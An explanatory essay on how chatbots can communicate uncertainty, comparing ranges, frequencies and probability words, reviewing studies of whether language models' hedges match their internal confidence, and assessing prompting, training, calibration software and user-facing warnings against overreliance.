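A range is most useful when the user needs to know an amount. Someone budgeting for a car repair wants to know that it will probably cost £400 but could cost £700. The range should come with a best estimate, because Ripberger and colleagues report that many readers are unsure which values within a range are more probable. Leaving out the best estimate may also reduce trust. In the third experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a range on its own lowered trust in an unemployment figure, while a range beside a central figure did not measurably lower it. Readers also need help to judge whether a range is wide. In their second experiment, halving or doubling the width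 of the range did not change how certain the number seemed to readers.

A range is less useful for the probability that a single claim is right. In the earlier example, acting on an answer was worth 100p − 90, where p is the probability that the answer is right. At 80%, this is −10. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 70% and 90%, the value ranges from −20 to 0 but still averages −10, so a user who has to decide now should do the same thing in both cases. The range matters mainly if the user can wait for more evidence, as with the untested drug. A range also helps define a probability word, as in "very likely (80–90%)". Otherwise, "about 80%" is enough.

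### Choosing the form

Frequencies such as "3 in 10" are not generally better than percentages, but they make it harder to leave out the group being counted. A writer can say "a 30% chance of side effects" without specifying 30% of what, but "3 in 10" sounds incomplete until the group is named. Ripberger and colleagues cite a study in which frequencies reduced errors, but the advantage largely disappeared when the percentages referred to an equally clear group. Percentages do seem to be a poor choice for rare events, because people are particularly likely to misinterpret them when they are small.

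When a chatbot compares two risks, it should use the same group size for both. The Japanese NSAID study compared kidney injury with and without the painkiller. If a chatbot gives the risks as "1 in 780 compared with 1 in 1,560", readers have to work out that the larger number is the smaller risk. "About 13 in 10,000 compared with about 6 in 10,000" is easier to compare, and it shows that doubling the risk added only about 6 cases per 10,000 people.

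A developer can choose the form by asking first whether there is any estimate worth giving, and then what it is an estimate of. The details in these examples are invented, apart from the kidney figures:

| What the chatbot can support | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How often something happens in a group | Frequency, with the group named | "About 13 in 10,000 people taking similar drugs together had a kidney injury." |
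| The probability that one claim is right, from estimates checked against results | Rounded percentage | "I'm about 80% sure that the deadline is 30 days." |
| An amount | Best estimate and range | "The repair will probably cost about £400. Nine in ten repairs like this cost between £250 and £700." |
| An estimate that nobody has checked, or evidence too thin for one | Words that describe the evidence or the gap | "I found one small study, and it lasted two weeks, so I can't say how likely this is to help." |
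| A rough idea, when little depends on the answer | A probability word | "That was probably her second film." |

Some answers need both a frequency and a percentage, which are easy to confuse. "I'm 80% sure that there's a 0.13% risk" is accurate, but few people will understand it. The chatbot should state the risk first, then explain the doubt and the reason for it in a separate sentence: "In one study, about 13 in 10,000 people had a kidney injury. They were also taking a water pill, so your risk may be different."

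## Making the model's words match its confidence

Choosing the right form doesn't help if a chatbot writes "I'm 80% sure" or "likely" about an answer in which its own confidence is 40%. A model might misuse "likely" because it interprets the word differently than people do, or it might interpret the word correctly and still use it in sentences it has little confidence in. Researchers have tested both possibilities and found that models interpret such words much better than they use them.

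### How models read probability words

A chatbot has to interpret probability words whenever it summarizes a doctor's letter or a forecast. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They repeated every request ten times and compared the results with human averages from 20 older studies.

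The models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed almost exactly with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models' numbers were usually a little higher. Across "likely" and "unlikely", for instance, they averaged around five points higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%, though some people take it to mean close to zero and others close to 50%.

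Petridis and colleagues warn that readers will therefore underestimate the risk when a model calls a side effect "unlikely". That follows from the averages for isolated words, but American readers of climate sentences put "unlikely" at 44%, so in some contexts readers would overestimate the risk instead. A five-point difference is also small compared with the effect of context on human readers.

The researchers also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a random number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was off from the original number by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four of the smaller models were off by more than 25 points, the average error of a program that always answers "50".

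Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that models diverge substantially from people. They combined older studies into a table of 115 phrases with the average probability that people give each one. Then they told several models to work hedges into their answers, recorded which answers were right, and had a program find the value for each phrase that best predicted this. These are some of the values for GPT-4o, an older model, on a set of science questions:

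| Phrase | People's average | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

GPT-4o does not read "likely" as "impossible". In the study by Petridis and colleagues, which tested 19 models, it ranked the words as people do and had a self-agreement error of only 7 points. The two studies' results differ because Petridis and colleagues asked what a word means, while Duan and colleagues measured how often answers containing it were right, which also depends on how well the model judges its own answers.

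The exact values in the table deserve little weight. The prompt asked for hedges and supplied a list of them, so some of GPT-4o's hedges may not have reflected its confidence. When an answer contained several hedges, the program averaged their values, so each phrase's value depended on which others appeared with it. "Confident", "positive" and "sure" all received exactly 84%, which suggests that the program had too few answers to tell them apart. On the same science questions, the values people ordinarily assign to GPT-4o's hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than semantic entropy did, so its hedges can't have been as misleading as the table implies.

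### Comparing each sentence with the model's confidence

Neither study compares a hedge with the model's own confidence in the sentence that contains it. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, did this for 16 models on 10 datasets. For each answer, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question. A second model, the judge, then checked every claim in the original answer against each of the 20. A sample that contradicts the claim counts as 1, one that supports it as 0, and one that doesn't settle the matter as 0.5. With K samples, the formula is

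model confidence = 1 − (sum of the counts ÷ K)

Suppose a chatbot writes, "The deadline is 30 days." Of the 20 samples, 13 support this, 5 contradict it and 2 don't mention a deadline. Each contradiction counts as 1 and each sample that doesn't mention a deadline counts as 0.5, for a total of 6. The model's confidence is therefore 1 − 6 ÷ 20 = 0.7.

The judge also rates how decisive the claim sounds, from 0 to 1. "The deadline is 30 days" would score about 1, which leaves a gap of 0.3. The judge is only a rough substitute for a human reader. On 800 texts, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

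A simple average of these gaps would give too high a score to a model that is sure of nearly everything. Liu, Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands of model confidence and give each band equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, because its wording matches its confidence perfectly in the top band and hardly at all in the bottom one. But a model that hedged every sentence equally, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score about 0.75, because it would be off by only 0.25 on average. Only a score above 0.75 therefore proves that a model varies its wording with its confidence.

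None of the models came close. Without an instruction to express doubt, their averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, about what they would have scored by always sounding certain. Many did sound certain nearly all the time, even when their samples disagreed. Using the best of several simple instructions for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but their successors still have the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a revised version of the measure. Even with prompts designed to improve faithful expression, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. Gemini was also more accurate than GPT-5, but across the older models greater accuracy did not reliably go with more faithful wording.

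### Judging hedges by the model's own standard

A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was around 0.9, the word would mislead readers, but a developer could automatically replace it with a more accurate one. Liu and Cohan's *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets.

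Liu and Cohan's main measure is marker internal confidence, the model's average confidence in sentences that use a given hedge in a given task. If a model writes "probably" in four trivia answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the marker internal confidence of "probably" is 0.8. Liu and Cohan then compare this average with the model's confidence in new sentences that use the same hedge. If its confidence in two new sentences is 0.9 and 0.6, the errors are 0.1 and 0.2, and the mean error is 0.15.

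This table shows the results for four of the models. The spread is the standard deviation of the hedges' values within a dataset, divided by their mean. The last column shows how well the ranking of hedges in one dataset matches the ranking in another, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Mean error, same task | Mean error, other tasks | Spread among hedges | Match in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
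| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 16% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 8% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 17% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 29% | 0.46 |

The confidence that each of GPT-5's hedges stood for was fairly stable within a task, but the mean error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on other tasks. If "probably" stood for a confidence of 0.8 in trivia, an error of 0.26 could mean it stood for 0.54 in medicine. These confidence values also tended to be lower on datasets where GPT-5 was less accurate. A program that converted its hedges into numbers would therefore need different values for each subject.

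Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, which looks better, but its hedges hardly differed from one another in meaning. Their mean was 0.8 and their spread was 8%, so most of them would stand for something between 0.74 and 0.86. Hedges can be accurate without being much use if nearly all of them mean "about 80%".

The high figures for ranking also depend on counting the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges. When Liu and Cohan left out that category, the match fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users of these models can learn something from whether a sentence has a hedge, but not much from whether the hedge is "probably" or "perhaps".

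### Prompting

The easiest remedy is to prompt the model to express its uncertainty. *MetaFaith* does this with prompts that describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with a basic instruction to express doubt and 0.75 with these prompts. Similar prompts without the description of the model's abilities reached 0.69, so most of the improvement didn't depend on it. Human annotators preferred answers from the *MetaFaith* prompts to those from the basic instruction in 83% of comparisons.

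However, a model could also score 0.75 by putting one middling hedge in every sentence. Liu and Cohan found a sign that something like this may be happening. When they used a similar prompt, the spread among hedges fell from 29% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 22% to 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt may partly be making models hedge more, rather than hedge the right sentences. A developer who tries such a prompt should check that confident answers still sound confident.

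The effect of a prompt also varies a lot between models, so a prompt that works on one needs to be tested again on another. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, told models to hedge when uncertain, converted the wording of each answer into a number, and checked the numbers against whether the answers were right. This measures calibration and how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC), not whether the wording matches the model's internal confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the instruction cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5's calibration error stayed at 0.47 and its AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53, so its wording was still almost no help in judging which answers to trust.

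Techniques for improving calibration can make faithful expression worse. Liu, Yona and colleagues combined three of them with a basic hedging instruction. On PopQA, two cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. The third, a simple mathematical adjustment called temperature scaling, lowered it only to 0.53 and helped in several other tests. So a developer who has improved a model's calibration can't assume that its sentences match its confidence.

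### Training

Companies that can retrain a model don't have to rely on instructions. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) take a model's own answers, add hedges that reflect how much its answers vary, and train the model on the result. They use the model's own answers because they want to change the wording of its answers but not their content.

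Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to express its confidence in words. They sampled ten answers per question from it and sorted the questions into five levels of confidence. Larger models then wrote example sentences for each level, such as "I'm pretty sure" for moderate confidence and "I'm not certain, but" for the lowest level short of declining. Training on these examples raised Qwen's AUROC on a set of general factual questions from 0.50 to 0.73. On the harder SimpleQA questions, AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and calibration error barely fell, from 0.78 to 0.76. Most of the trained model's answers to those questions were wrong, and it still sounded far too sure of them.

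Liu, Caciularu and colleagues first train the model to state its confidence as a number, and add hedges later. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more probable. The model writes several answers to each question, with a confidence number beside every sentence. The program scores an answer higher if its stated confidence matches how consistently the model gives the same information, and also if the answer is correct, well calibrated and in the required format.

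Their main addition is that the model must also predict how faithful its scores are, from 0 to 1. If an answer's scores are more faithful than the average for its group, the program multiplies that advantage by

2 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

A perfect prediction multiplies the advantage by 2. If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual figure is 0.5, the multiplier is 2 − (0.9 − 0.5)² = 1.84. This small difference adds up over thousands of answers. After training, another model turns the numbers into hedges that suit the topic and the reader.

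The researchers compared this with the alternatives on two small models. The figures are averages over ten datasets, with faithfulness on the revised measure:

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Eikema and colleagues' training | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
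| Ordinary reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with self-prediction, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The full method did best on both models, and almost all of the improvement remained when the numerical confidence was expressed in words. The improvement also carried over to mathematics and science questions, although all the training questions came from PopQA.

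The table also shows that the other remedies can reduce accuracy or faithfulness. The prompt lowered each model's accuracy by three or four percentage points. Eikema and colleagues' method did not change Llama's accuracy but cut Qwen's by 17 points, although it was meant to leave the answers unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen slightly less faithful. Even the full method depends on choosing the training questions carefully. When the researchers chose them at random, Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.

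When a model's words match its confidence more closely, that confidence can also be a less accurate guide to whether its answers are right. Llama's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.26 after the full method and 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, on models with at most 8 billion parameters, so a company with a much larger model would have to repeat it before relying on the result.

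### Turning an estimate into a phrase

A developer can also leave the model as it is and have separate software choose the hedge. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. It estimates the model's confidence, corrects the estimate using already checked answers, picks matching hedges from a list and has a language model rewrite the sentence.

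When a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit, a simplified version could have the software put the question to the model ten times. If the model answers "30 days" seven times, "14 days" twice and "60 days" once, the software keeps "30 days", with a raw confidence of p = 0.7.

Next comes the correction, because answers with 70% agreement may not be right 70% of the time. Yeh and colleagues use a standard formula called Platt scaling:

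corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = w × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + b

The software finds the w and b that best fit the checked answers. If w = 0.8 and b = −0.27, then x = 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.27 = 0.41, and the corrected confidence is 0.60.

The software then looks for a phrase that people read as about 60%. In the table that Duan and colleagues compiled, "I think it's" averages 63%, "very likely" 85% and "almost certain" 92%, so "I think" is the best fit of the three. The software adds the number as well:

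> I think your landlord has 30 days to return the deposit, but I'm only about 60% sure.

Without the correction, the sentence would have read "about 70% sure", which would have been more faithful to the model's raw signal but less accurate. The tenant needs to know how often such answers are right, so the software should use the corrected figure when it has one.

Ten samples are too few to support finer distinctions than this. A model with a 50% chance of giving a particular answer each time will still give it in at least seven of ten samples about 17% of the time.

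Yeh and colleagues tested their system on five models and three datasets, with 20 samples per question. When the checked answers came from the same dataset as the test questions, the calibration error of the finished wording fell by 45% to 59% on average. When they came from a different dataset, it fell by 30% to 62%, so the correction seems to carry over reasonably well. The system did better than telling the model to hedge. It also did better than giving the rewriting model the corrected estimate without the list of phrases, which suggests that the list helps models choose a hedge even when they have the estimate. But three small language models, not people, judged how confident the sentences sounded, so the results don't show how much human readers would gain.

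This remedy doesn't change the model, so unlike training, it can't damage the model's knowledge. The rewriting can still introduce errors. A model that is supposed to soften "30 days" might write "30 days or longer", which appears in none of the samples. Inserting the hedging phrase into a fixed template avoids that, but templates get repetitive. In the comparison by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, human annotators preferred the rewritten hedges at least 95% of the time to those from Eikema and colleagues' method, which kept repeating the same phrases and sentence structures.

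The biggest drawback of sampling is its cost, and the user may also have to wait for the extra answers. A model trained to state its own confidence needs to generate only one answer and a rewrite, so a company with millions of users has good reason to pay for the training. A developer who uses someone else's model can reserve sampling for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

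## Placing the warning and testing whether it helps

A hedge that matches the model's confidence exactly is still useless if the user ignores it, and harmful if it leads the user to reject correct answers. Researchers use "overreliance" to mean accepting a wrong AI answer and "underreliance" to mean rejecting a correct one. Developers add warnings to reduce overreliance, but warnings often increase underreliance too, so developers have to measure both.

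### Better decisions, not lower trust

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user who accepts them all scores 80. The developer then adds warnings, and the user rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones. Working alone on the 22 rejected questions, the user gets half of them right:

| | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 20 | 8 |
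| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 0 | 10 |
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 70 |
| Rejected questions the user gets right alone | 0 | 11 |
| Score | 80 | 81 |

Overreliance fell by 60%, which would look like a triumph if nobody measured anything else. The user gained one right answer.

The gain depends on how well the user does after rejecting an answer. If a is the chance of getting a rejected question right alone, then

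change in score = a × (wrong answers rejected) − (1 − a) × (right answers rejected)

When *a* is 50%, the warnings raise the score by 6 − 5 = 1 point. At 40%, the same warnings lower it by 1.2 points. At 90%, which a user might reach with a good reference page, they raise it by 9.8 points. So a link to the right page may help the user more than better wording.

Checking also takes time. The earlier arithmetic counted a right answer as +10, acting on a wrong one as −90 and a check as −5. Turning one wrong answer into a right one therefore gains 100, but checking 22 answers loses 110, so these warnings leave the user slightly worse off.

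Lower trust is even weaker evidence that a warning helps. A user who becomes suspicious of everything and rejects 22 answers at random will, on average, reject 4.4 wrong answers and 17.6 right ones. Overreliance falls by 22%, but the score also drops, to 73.4.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

The best-known test of hedges is still an early experiment on AI answers from 2023. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could search the web.

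| | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers, while the impersonal ones did neither. But the two wordings did not differ significantly on these measures, so this is weaker evidence for "I'm not sure" than it seems.

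The impersonal hedges may have been better at showing people which answers to doubt. In that group, participants agreed with 85% of answers without a hedge and 71% of answers with one. In the first-person group, they agreed with 80% and 73%. Only the impersonal group's difference was statistically significant. "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of the whole system. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again.

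Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The improvement must have come from people taking extra care. People in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Random hedges could help only because the AI was so often wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. By these rough estimates, random hedges lower overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal wording, the threshold is about 57%. GPT-5.6-sol was right about 82% of the time in the September audit, so a developer can't expect hedges to help users of such a model unless the hedges appear mostly on wrong answers.

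### What users think a model knows

A user who sees only the text of an answer has little to go on. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's own confidence reaches the reader. In the first of two sets of experiments, they gave 122 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now outdated, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared people's estimates with the models' internal probabilities, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

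| | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than a coin toss, and they generally thought the models were more accurate than they were.

In the second set, with another 179 people, the answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident in an answer when its opening expressed more certainty. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, but long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with none). Developers should therefore keep the explanation of a doubtful answer short, because a longer one will make the answer more convincing but no more likely to be right.

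Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a recalculation of existing data, so nobody had used a chatbot whose hedges always matched its confidence.

The better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They could tell which answers were doubtful but had no better answers to replace them with. In the worked example, the value of *a* would be too low for the warnings to be worthwhile.

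### Standing notices

One good experiment suggests that a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is not the least useful kind of warning, even though it is the easiest to provide and is the same for every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o, then a leading model, on 400 people. The tasks were logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and guessing how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw the advice and answered again. One group saw the advice with a fixed reminder to verify it, another saw it with the uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw it in a form that left them to work out the answer themselves. A fourth group saw it unchanged.

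These measures reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people use less advice, whether good or bad. Only the reminder helped people choose better between the advice and their own judgment, and only on the LSAT questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and left people with a worse impression of the advice.

That counts in favor of the plain notice, but each participant answered only four questions. The experiment couldn't show whether regular chatbot users would still read the notice after seeing it under every answer for months.

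*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people about texts that had either no disclaimer or one in small print, bold print or a banner. Placement had no significant effect on how strongly people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But each person rated about ten texts, some without a disclaimer, and even those got an average influence rating of 3.1 out of 5. The texts with a disclaimer averaged between 3.2 and 3.4, so the question apparently measured very little. One respondent commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, and trusted it more as a result.

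### One score, marked steps or marked words

A mark on the answer itself can at least differ from one answer to the next. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how detailed such marks should be. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, and again half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw the text with the model's low-probability words shaded red.

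| | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing marked | 67% | 4.3 | 66% |
| One score | 66% | 4.1 | 62% |
| Marked steps | 67% | 4.0 | 65% |
| Marked words | 73% | 4.2 | 65% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. With 384 decisions in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about ten points or more, so it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit or harm.

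Marking words made people agree with the AI more, by about 6 points whether it was right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people locally, presumably because a few red words make the rest look verified. Word probabilities depend on the choice of wording as well as on the facts.

Marking the reasoning steps, by contrast, led people to check the answers less often. They clicked a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

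The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores were token probabilities, while the other scores were numbers the model generated when prompted, and a bar, a diagram and red shading don't look equally alarming. The scores were also uncalibrated, so the results apply to the uncertainty displays a developer could easily build today, and more accurate scores might work better.

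Simple labels don't appear to have a strong effect even when tested on many more people. For the main experiment in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot each. Each contained a right or wrong answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave five times the proper starting dose. Some screenshots had a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%) or source icons, and others had none of these.

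People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, both well above the midpoint. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust. This is only weak evidence against the indicators, because someone who knows the answer no longer needs an estimate. But the effects were small even before that, and people trusted medical answers less regardless of the indicator.

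Eight interviews suggest one reason for the small effects. Some interviewees took "confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, how closely the answer followed its source, or that the AI had already double-checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" will check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error. This is another reason to say what a percentage refers to.

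### A caveat beside the claim

Stating the doubt in the sentence it applies to avoids several of these problems, because the user doesn't have to match a score to a claim or guess what red shading means. There is little direct evidence, but it shows how accurate the placement has to be.

In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged an AI system's turns in a shared task. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns that were wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the right turns barely changed. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, 29 fell on wrong turns and 13 on right ones:

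| The model's own hedges | Accepted without a hedge | Accepted with hedges in use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong turns with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Right turns with a hedge | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong turns the model failed to hedge | 56% | 62% |

About 69% of the hedges were on wrong turns. A 16-point drop in acceptance on 29 wrong turns prevents between four and five bad acceptances, and a 38-point drop on 13 right turns loses about five good ones, so the benefit and the harm roughly cancel out. People also accepted slightly more of the errors that had no hedge, perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign of safety.

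Explaining the AI's doubt may add little to stating it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a test in which some people got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, some an explanation of its verdict and some neither. The explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so they did respond to the level of certainty. However, self-reports can miss changes in behavior, and an explanation that tells users which fact to look up might help more than one that describes the AI's doubts.

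A caveat beside every doubtful claim becomes unmanageable in a report of several pages. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lists the most doubtful phrases in order of priority and suggests what might be wrong with each and how to check it. They compared it with ordinary low, medium and high labels on every sentence. Each of 18 participants reviewed two long texts by a small model, one with each interface, and could make five checks per text.

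With the sentence labels, participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. With U-Lens they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wrote better notes for the colleague who was supposed to use the text. Even with U-Lens, their verdicts on what they checked were right only 73% of the time. The figure was 63% with the labels, but with so few people the difference was not significant.

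The main danger of marking suspect sentences is that people stop checking the unmarked ones. One participant said of a sentence the tool hadn't marked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Mei and colleagues also chose texts with a moderate number of errors. In a long report with a single mistake, a list of a dozen suspected errors would mostly waste the reader's time.

For a short answer, I would put the caveat in the sentence it applies to and leave the other sentences plain. Ranked lists make sense for long documents that someone will check anyway, provided the tool displays a warning that it may have missed errors. A standing notice can stay, since it has almost no downside, but it should not count as the warning for a dangerous answer. The case for shading individual words is the weakest.

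### Showing sources instead

A model can cite a source without judging its own reliability, so citations avoid the problem of unreliable confidence estimates. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that reading the AI's sources was among the most common ways to check an answer, while asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common.

People overstate how often they read sources. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked a link for about a third of the answers but reported relying on the linked pages for about two-thirds. One participant said that if a link's title agreed with the AI, the answer must be right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust even when they barely support the answer.

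Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted the relevant passage next to the claim, so they could check the claim without opening a page. For the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril, a chatbot could quote the drug label's sentence about elderly patients and weak kidneys. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear on the page, which is much easier than estimating the chance that an answer is true. The program can't confirm that the passage supports the claim, but a reader who sees the two together has a fair chance of noticing if it doesn't.

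Sources don't help when the doubt concerns the model's own work, such as a calculation or a guess at what the user meant. In those cases, the model should still state how confident it is.

### Why the results differ

The two medical experiments used questions from the same collection, and in both the AI was wrong half the time. Hedges raised accuracy in one, while scores and shading had no measurable effect in the other. The warnings differed, but so did the participants. Without any warning, participants agreed with the AI 81% of the time in Kim and colleagues' experiment, run in 2023, and 67% of the time in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, published in 2026. Many people in the later experiment said they already knew that AI makes mistakes. Some of that skepticism may come from recruiting people with degrees and chatbot experience, and from putting a search panel on the screen.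 But if the public in general has become warier of AI, there is less overreliance for a warning to reduce.

Caution also helps users far more when an AI is wrong half the time than when they use a good chatbot. Researchers include many wrong answers because they need enough of them to study, and Steyvers and colleagues likewise picked questions on which their models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much people overrely on AI in ordinary use, or how much a warning would help them.

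The studies also differed in what people could do about a doubtful answer. Kim and colleagues let people search the web, and those without AI got 74% of the questions right, so a participant who distrusted the AI had a better source to turn to. The people who tried to improve on GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had only their own knowledge.

The answers in the main experiments were prepared in advance, so participants could not question them or add relevant details, such as a kidney problem. Most experiments lasted a single session, too short for users to learn how good the warnings were or to grow tired of them. Many of the questions were about medicine but not about the participant's own health. Someone deciding whether to take a tablet may check the answer more carefully than a paid volunteer would, or less carefully if they want it to be yes.

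Most of the models were old, and their successors make fewer and probably less obvious errors, so the percentages are unlikely to hold for newer models. Habits such as trusting long explanations and skipping unmarked text are likely to persist because they come from readers.

### A test a developer could run

A warning's effect depends heavily on the product and its users, so a developer has to test it on both. Suppose a company runs a chatbot for pharmacy customers. It could take several hundred real customer questions, with the customers' permission and their names removed, and have its current model answer them. Pharmacists would then mark each answer right or wrong and note which errors could seriously harm someone.

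The test should keep the natural share of wrong answers. If 80% are right, participants should see about 80% right answers, even though adding errors would make the test cheaper. The company would assign people at random to five groups:

| Group | What it sees | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The question and a web search | How well people do alone |
| No warning | The AI's answers | The score to beat |
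| Standing notice | The same answers under a fixed line | Whether the cheapest option is enough |
| Placed caveats | Caveats beside the claims the model doubts | The design under test |
| Random caveats | As many caveats, beside claims chosen at random | Whether the caveats inform people or just make them wary |

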